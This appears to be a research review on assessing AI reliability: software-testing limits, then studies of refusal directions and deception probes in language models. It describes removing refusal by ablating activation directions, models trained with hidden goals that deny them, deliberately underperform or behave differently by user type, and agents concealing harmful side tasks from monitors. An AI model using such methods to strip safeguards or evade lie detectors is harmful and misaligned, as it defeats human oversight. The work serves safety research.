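In software testing, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* that mutants were about as easy for tests to detect as real faults, while faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*. For 73 per cent of the faults, tests that exposed the real fault also detected additional mutants of the common types. For 17 per cent, no suitable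 kind of mutant existed, often because the fault was a wrong algorithm or missing code.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) were more sceptical in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* Larger sets of tests tend to kill more mutants and find more real faults, so the two go together even if neither predicts the other. Among sets of the same size, the study found only weak correlations between mutation score and real fault detection, although the sets with the highest scores detected significantly more real faults than randomly chosen ones. Mutants therefore seem useful for improving a set of tests, but a mutation score of 90 per cent does not mean the tests would find 90 per cent of real bugs.

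### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) adapted code coverage to neural networks. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. They used it to guide a search for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, and found thousands of errors, including some in networks for steering cars.

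However, the analogy with code is loose. A bug in a program is often in a particular line, which must run to expose it, whereas a network's mistakes usually arise from many neurons together. A neuron that has exceeded the threshold once may behave differently when different neurons are active with it.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that earlier successes came from searching for adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, rather than from higher coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by generating inputs designed to increase it. These inputs revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular outputs.

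Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) later applied such measures to language models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They found that ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, activate noticeably different sets of neurons, and they could use the difference to detect jailbreaks. This supports a claim about monitoring those kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that a test set that activates more neurons would find more of a model's failures.

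Assessors still mostly judge classifiers in safety-critical systems by counting errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists the usual measures as accuracy, sensitivity, precision and others calculated from right and wrong answers.

### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

Counting errors becomes impractical when the acceptable number is very small. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

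In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a slightly stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A system that only just met it would fail on average once every ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

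Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years because the later bugs would show up so rarely.

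Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times that estimate after 130. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

Redundancy does not remove the problem. Suppose several teams write versions of the same program, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider the case where they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who took this as evidence of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about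 a thousand.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 16 days. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers must also check every answer.

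### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument, which starts from an assessor's prior beliefs and updates them as evidence arrives. If the assessor begins with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for *t*₀ hours without failing, then the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Claiming an even chance of lasting a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, unless the assessor has other reasons for confidence.

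Such reasons exist, but they are often weaker than they appear. A developer may have used the same method successfully on ten earlier products. With no prior knowledge about the method, a similar calculation gives an 11/12 chance that it succeeds again, which is encouraging but far below the confidence an airliner needs. Mathematical proof can also help, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence justified somewhat stronger claims, but still not as strong as an airliner needs.

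Some engineers have since defended more modest uses of numbers. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

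Faster computers have made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but say that the testing equipment then becomes the source of doubt. Testers need an oracle, a way to decide whether each answer is correct. If the oracle is wrong in the same cases as the system, millions of tests will not expose the error. They also say that the lowest failure probability anyone can justify depends on the system and the available evidence, and they reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that this limit is a fixed figure such as one in 10,000.

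Judging the answers is especially hard when a safeguard changes what happens next. If a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors simulate what would have happened otherwise, though the simulation is itself uncertain. Their main result is that records that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

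Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a way to combine testing with other evidence. Assessors often lack grounds for a complete set of prior beliefs, but they may be able to justify one statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that a system fails on no more than one occasion in a million. The method considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the most pessimistic. If *θ* is the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most *ε*, then after *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that it is at most some larger value *p* is at least

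*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the assessors want 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 trials. Testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. With *θ* at 0.9 and *ε* at one in a million, 7,500 are enough. If *θ* is only 0.5, they need about 29,700, so the prior evidence barely reduces the testing required. The two kinds of confidence differ slightly in meaning, but Zhao and colleagues compare them because people use both to make decisions. They accept that some targets will remain too demanding to verify.

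An interpretability-based claim could in principle contribute to *θ*, because a convincing account of how a model refuses dangerous requests might justify more confidence than the model's test results alone. The calculation would then depend on how often such accounts are right, which would take separate experiments to establish.

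## Is refusal located in one place inside a language model?

Late in a chat model's training, developers teach it to refuse requests such as one for help making a weapon. In 2024, researchers reported that a single direction in the model's activations controlled refusal in every model they examined. Others have since retested this claim on new models, new requests and other kinds of refusal, so it is a good case for seeing how well an account of a model's internals holds up.

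### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models from five families. The smallest had 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had 72 billion. The team gave each model 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, recorded the activations just before the reply began, and subtracted one average from the other:

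*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *x*(harmful request) − (1/*n*) Σ *x*(harmless request)

Here *x* is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and *n* is 128. Researchers call this method difference in means. The result reflects every difference between the two sets of requests, including accidental ones such as length.

Each layer and position gives a different *r*. The team kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests. To test whether this direction was necessary for refusal, they removed the component along *r* from every activation and gave the models 100 new harmful requests. Models that had refused nearly all such requests now mostly complied. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added *r* to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga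 on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9 per cent before. Scores on a truthfulness test did fall consistently, by about two points in that model. This may be because some of the test's questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which models also tend to refuse to discuss.

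One result in the same paper fits the claim less well. The team removed *r* from three Llama 2 models and tested them on another set of 159 harmful requests. With their default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, the models gave harmful answers to only 4 to 23 per cent of the requests, compared with 61 to 80 per cent without it. Evidently, something other than *r* could still prevent these models from giving harmful answers, and the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain it.

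Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, which is fair. They showed that each model had at least one direction that passed both tests on the requests they used. They did not show that this direction was the only one, and they acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that would pass the same tests. They started from a random direction instead of averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step until adding more of it made refusal more likely and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

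They then searched for whole families of such directions. Take *N* directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ at right angles to each other, where the last subscript stands for *N*, and mix them in any proportions that are not negative:

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The mixtures form a cone, and the team looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, found cones of up to five dimensions in all of them, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions. In the larger cones, more of the sampled directions had little effect. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, going beyond four dimensions brought no further gain.

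So the direction that Arditi and colleagues found is not unique. But a cone does not prove that a model has several separate mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer.

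Even under this condition, removing any one of several directions reduced refusal more than removing a random direction did, although each new direction had less effect than the one before. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, each additional direction removed reduced refusal further. Removing four together had more effect than removing the difference-in-means direction.

Removing any one of these directions weakened refusal, so they seem to be partial contributors rather than backups for one another. However, self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for a removed component, complicates any test by removal.

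This kind of search can also find directions that affect a model's output but play no part in its normal operation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by finding text that weakened one of the independent directions when added to a request, so a model's input can at least influence that direction. Because they trained every direction towards the same target replies, they may also have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

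### Judging harm and refusing

A model presumably has to recognise that a request is dangerous before refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that these two steps show up in the activations at different token positions. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which in a chat model comes a few formatting tokens later.

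The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the user's words, activations for the accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model was also about to answer. Activations therefore clustered by harmfulness at the first position and by the coming reply at the second. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

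Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the test of sufficiency can't distinguish judging a request harmful from deciding to refuse it. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues described a request, such as one for help with baking a cake, and asked the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

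This matters for monitoring, because a model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from Qwen2's internal representation of harmfulness and tested it on harmful requests written in persuasive language. It classified 75 per cent of them correctly, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) uses the same distinction in training, linking the two directions to make a model safer.

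The causal evidence is less consistent in other models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harmfulness direction to two models. This reversed 33 per cent of the judgements made by Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23 per cent at first, but none when the experiment was repeated at a matched strength with random directions for comparison.

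### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to danger. A user may ask for something the model can't do, leave out essential information, or treat the model as if it had a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of requests covering these cases, safety, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They calculated a difference-in-means direction for each set in three models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters.

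In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

Adding each direction nevertheless had much the same effect. The team used 200 test requests, chosen so that each model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90 per cent. The refusals differed mainly in style. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, another made it express confusion briefly, and the safety directions made it mention harm or illegality.

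Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for how often a model refuses. Their main figures are weak evidence for this, because a model that refuses nearly everything gets the same score regardless of the cause, but they also reported a similar pattern at lower strengths, with some directions taking effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception and left Qwen's refusals almost unchanged.

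Removing the directions revealed larger differences. The team removed each one on a pool of requests that the models normally refused, then did the same with a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets. The table shows the share of refusals that became answers.

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Most effective single kind | 14.1% | 39.1% | 73.5% |
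| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The mixture is still one direction, so these results are compatible with a version of the original claim. They also show how much a direction depends on the requests used to find it. Joad and colleagues looked for what the kinds of refusal share by using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of learned features. In Gemma and Llama, they found a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to particular topics or styles.

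However, the paper's figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile. It reports that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse and left only 30 to 50 per cent of the refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests, yet the pooled results for Gemma changed by only 1.8 per cent.

### When removing one direction fails

In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson published a comparison of four models. Three of them received the same set of harmful requests, none of which had been used to find the direction.

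| Model | Refusals before removal | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% |

In Llama, removing the direction also reduced accuracy on a test of moral judgement from 75 to 60 per cent, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore affected more than refusal in that model. Further experiments, which copied activations between matched requests, suggested that this was because Llama's refusals drew on much the same moral content as its moral judgements, whereas OLMo's depended mainly on a narrower signal of harm.

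The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes out a chain of reasoning before it replies. Reblitz-Richardson tried three directions on it. The first, taken at the end of the prompt, turned only 4 per cent of held-out refusals into coherent answers. The second, taken from the last token of the reasoning, changed none. The third, averaged over the whole reasoning, stopped refusal in 88 per cent of cases, but only because the model's text became incoherent. A test that only looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have counted this as a success.

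A direction can also control refusal without being produced by any one component or small group of components. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in OLMo contributed to the refusal direction. The top head supplied 11.7 per cent of the heads' total contribution, the top ten supplied 45 per cent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. The layers' neurons also contributed.

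The result for OLMo also depends on how the direction is removed. The figures in the table come from editing the model's weights. In a separate experiment, Reblitz-Richardson left the weights alone and removed the direction from one layer's output while the model ran. Refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused, all in coherent text. Removing five random directions changed none of the 100 decisions. The direction was clearly involved in refusal, but removing it at that layer did not stop the model from refusing.

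### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

If refusal worked like a switch, it should be about as easy to turn on as to turn off. In August 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, using questions with two possible answers, A and B. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one instructing the model to answer and the other instructing it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write "REFUSE" instead.

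In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on activations from the second version recovered the correct answer perfectly, although the model never gave it. This is good evidence that the model had worked out the answer. It doesn't show where the refusal came from, and the probe's success would be a poor predictor of the model's output.

The team then copied activations between the two versions. Copying them at a single position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model give the correct answer every time, although half of the replies also contained words of refusal. It was harder to produce refusal by copying activations from the refusing run into the answering run. The table shows the results at the layer where this worked best.

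| Positions copied | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Last one | 50% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% |

Stopping the model from answering was therefore easier than making it refuse. Copying four positions undid the effect of copying three, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to interference between positions that they haven't explained. Copying the layer's complete state worked, but copying only the output of a single attention head, all the layer's attention heads, or all its neurons had no effect in either direction.

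The asymmetry might occur with any reply other than A or B, not only with refusal. In a control experiment, the instruction was to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, and a single position was enough to switch the model both ways. This suggested that refusal was special, but the wrong letter, unlike "REFUSE", is one of the two expected answers. The team also tried instructions to write words such as "PASS". A single position again released the answer, but they didn't measure how many positions it took to bring "PASS" back.

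The average difference between the answering and refusing runs also gave a direction, and most of the differences between individual pairs of runs lay along it. In the 7B model, adding a small amount of this direction stopped all correct answers, but it took four times as much to make the model refuse in 84 per cent of cases. In the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5, adding or removing the direction had no effect. In two Gemma 4 models, removing it restored the answers, but adding it did not produce refusals.

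In these cases, the model refused because of an instruction in the prompt, and a model may handle such an instruction differently from a dangerous request it has learned to refuse. Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with some ordinary harmful requests, but they kept only requests that produced stable refusals and don't claim the sample is representative.

### Which results conflict?

Most of these findings can be true together. Zhao and colleagues separated two things that Arditi and colleagues had already said their method might confuse. Arditi and colleagues also warned that their results might not extend to untested models, and GPT-OSS-20B was released after their study. The failure on that model limits how widely their claim applies, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 13 earlier results.

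The results for Llama 3 8B are harder to reconcile. In the 2024 study, removing one direction largely stopped this model from refusing harmful requests. In the test by Joad and colleagues, removing a very similar safety direction changed only 14.1 per cent of refusals. The second test included many requests that weren't dangerous, used 32 examples of each type to find the direction instead of 128, and judged refusals with a trained classifier instead of a list of phrases. Any of these differences might explain some of the gap, but the paper's account of safety refusals collapsing suggests that the mix of requests doesn't fully explain it.

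The two experiments on OLMo conflict more directly, because they used the same model and much the same direction. Reblitz-Richardson treats the two forms of removal as different tools and bases claims about removing refusal only on the edit to the weights. That is reasonable, but it means the claim "this direction is necessary for refusal" is incomplete without a description of how the direction was removed.

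A simpler explanation for the inert directions in the larger Qwen models may be that Liu and colleagues tested the wrong layers. They used the same three layers as in the 7B model, but in the 32B model even copying the complete state had no effect at those layers and worked only much deeper in the network. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 72B. Adding its refusal direction a quarter or half of the way through the layers did not cause refusal at any strength, but adding it three quarters of the way through made the model refuse everything. Wollschläger and colleagues did find directions that controlled refusal in the 14B model, although they studied harmful requests and not orders to withhold an answer.

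### What "refusal is here" can mean

The best-supported reading of "refusal is located in one place" is a claim about the effect of an intervention. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, removing one direction from the weights reduced refusals on a set of held-out harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero. Other researchers can check this claim because it specifies the model, the requests, the change and the measure. If any of these changes, the claim needs to be tested again. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size and design, removing one direction eliminated only some of the refusals.

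Saying that refusal is located "here" can also mean that this is where one can detect that a model is about to refuse, such as the end of the prompt in the work of Zhao and colleagues. Experiments that add or remove a direction do not test this claim about monitoring.

Researchers may not yet have found everything that can produce a refusal in any of these models. Wollschläger and colleagues kept finding more directions when they looked, and say others may remain. The effect of the system prompt in Llama 2 also suggests that different mechanisms can handle the same kind of request under different conditions.

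All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most of it from models that answer without reasoning first. Many current models do reason first, but GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of these on which Reblitz-Richardson reports trying to remove refusal. That model's decision could still change after it had read the request. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument into its reasoning that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. Inserting the opposite kind of argument turned 6 of 10 refusals into answers. These are small samples from one model, but they suggest that refusal may depend partly on the reasoning a model writes, which a search for a single direction at a single moment could miss.

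## Can deception be located or detected inside a language model?

A model's reply usually shows whether it refused but not whether it lied, because lying depends on what the model represents as true and, on stricter definitions, on what it is trying to achieve. Researchers therefore need another way to identify deceptive replies before they can test a claim about deception. Probes can now pick out many statements that contradict what a model represents as true, but there is much less evidence about which components produce lies than about which produce refusals.

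### One reply, four explanations

A language model could give the same false reply, word for word, as an honest error, role-play, a lie or strategic deception. Suppose a coding model tells its user that all the tests passed when two of them failed. This is an honest error if the model misread the log, and role-play if the user asked for a scene in which a programmer reports to a manager. It is a lie if the model had the correct result and told the opposite to a user who wanted the truth. The lie is strategic deception if the model told it so that the user would release the code without checking further. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome.

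Lying and strategic deception overlap, but neither includes the other. A model can deceive with true statements, for example by mentioning only the tests that passed, and it can also state a falsehood by reflex. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To test whether a model's deception is strategic, researchers have to change what the other party knows and see whether the model adapts its behaviour to suit. The most serious risks come from planned deception, which a detector that works on reflexive falsehoods may miss.

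### Where do the right answers come from?

Chat models seldom lie unprompted, so researchers often place them in a story that gives them a reason to lie. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

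Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a dataset that covers both lies that a prompt induces and lies that a model has learned in training. In an early version, the user asked a multiple-choice question about biology and said that a correct answer would help build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user, so it was probably not trying to deceive.

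Some labels in the published dataset may also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used a model without safety training to check the answers marked as correct in this part of the dataset. For replies from Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model's answers conflicted with 34 per cent of the "lie" labels and 13 per cent of the "honest" labels. If the checking model was right, even a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

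A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini maintained that it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when they showed it convincing evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, a test that labelled "I am Qwen" a lie would penalise a detector for correctly classifying the statement as honest.

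Many researchers therefore aim only to detect known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. A model might count as believing an answer if, for example, it gives that answer every time it is asked a neutral version of the question. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, but point out that role-play and changes of belief cause the same difficulties as before.

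Researchers can also take labels from the reasoning that many models write before they reply. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models. However, every lie in such a test set is one the model discussed in writing, so the test can't show whether a detector would catch a lie the model didn't write about.

### A probe trained on two instructions

Several later studies build on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2025. They presented simple true statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, to a model as its own replies. Each statement appeared once with instructions to pretend to be honest and once with instructions to pretend to be deceptive. They then trained the probe, a linear classifier, to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would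 not just learn whether the statement was true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the resulting probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on more realistic tests, including one in which a simulated trader conceals insider dealing from its manager. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code had set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

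In this probe's training data, the model is only told to pretend and doesn't deceive anyone, so the probe might respond to pretence in general. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play. They tested the same kind of probe in Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies.

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The original probe averaged 0.689 over the ten sets. On one part of MASK its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than the lies.

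Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice among three layers for under 3 per cent. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but this overstates what a developer could expect, because the team used the test results to make the choice.

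Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain something that separates the two classes, but it may be an accidental feature of each dataset. Developers need a probe that still works on lies unlike those in its training data.

### Models trained to lie

A deployed model might have acquired a hidden aim in training, and nothing in its prompt would reveal it. To imitate this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, each with one of seven hidden behaviours. One model acts as if its user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but says no when asked whether it knows the user's gender.

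The team discarded replies from the trained models if the written reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on new kinds of question, and two versions of Qwen trained to assume a gender did so in 60 and 78 per cent of cases. This is better evidence of a belief than most earlier studies offered. It is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it said already amounts to detecting a lie, so the test leaves out lies that no method can detect.

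The table shows median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies induced by a prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

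A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the learned lies. It had an advantage because the team had selected lies that showed in the reasoning.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's collapse came partly from its threshold, which the team had set using ordinary requests and which no longer separated lies from honest replies. The probe's AUROC fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest replies.

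Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had made the lies harder to detect by using a prompt to give the gender behaviour to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The Goldowsky-Dill probe again scored no better than chance, so it probably can't detect that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the decline in its score.

### Larger probes and more examples

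*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., October 2026) reported much better results from larger probes and a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Most examples end with a question about the assistant's earlier conduct, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant's reply. They include all four combinations of a true or false earlier answer with a "Yes" or "No" reply, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising a false answer or the word "No". It has to detect whether the last reply is false given what came before.

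The larger probes read six layers and many tokens at once, instead of one layer at one token. The researchers tested them on models carrying out long tasks with software tools. In some runs, the model's instructions also contained a harmful side task that the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves. They compared the probe's scores for the two answers to judge whether "No" would be a lie.

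On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On Qwen 3.5 397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse as monitors, but only because their providers blocked many requests.

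Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the same test episodes, so these results don't show whether a threshold would still work on new tasks, where the earlier probe had failed. The agents were also following instructions to pursue the side task, and a model that deceives without being told to might differ internally.

Another test used models developed in China, which sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. A monitor with the same training might not recognise these answers as false. In all but the smallest model, the probes separated clearly deceptive answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

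The team also examined eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Each model falsely denied having its own goal and truthfully denied having other goals. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. The team kept only lies that showed in the model's reasoning, so these cases are clearer than those a developer would meet in practice.

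A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The probe may still be useful if a model learns to control those probabilities, but probing the models' internals added little in this test.

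The labelling problem affects even the newest results, including those for the mathematics model. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe worked properly, because the model may not have believed, when asked, that it had a hidden goal. After they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. Yet Cooney and colleagues found that their mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new problems. Both accounts could be right if the belief is active only in some contexts. Without another way to establish what the model believed, nobody can tell whether the probe or the label was wrong in the original result.

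The eighth model promoted a fictional cloud company only when its instructions said the user was a business customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2 per cent of the same denials, no better than chance. In engineering terms, the hidden goal was a dormant fault, so an auditor who tested the model only with the free-customer instructions would have found no sign of it.

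### What a flag means when lies are rare

The best of these probes would still raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. A million replies will include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest replies. The share of flags that are correct is

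95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094

or about 1 in 106. If the probe caught only 73.2 per cent of the lies, as in the corrected replication, about 1 flag in 138 would be correct. Improving detection therefore changes the result much less than reducing false alarms.

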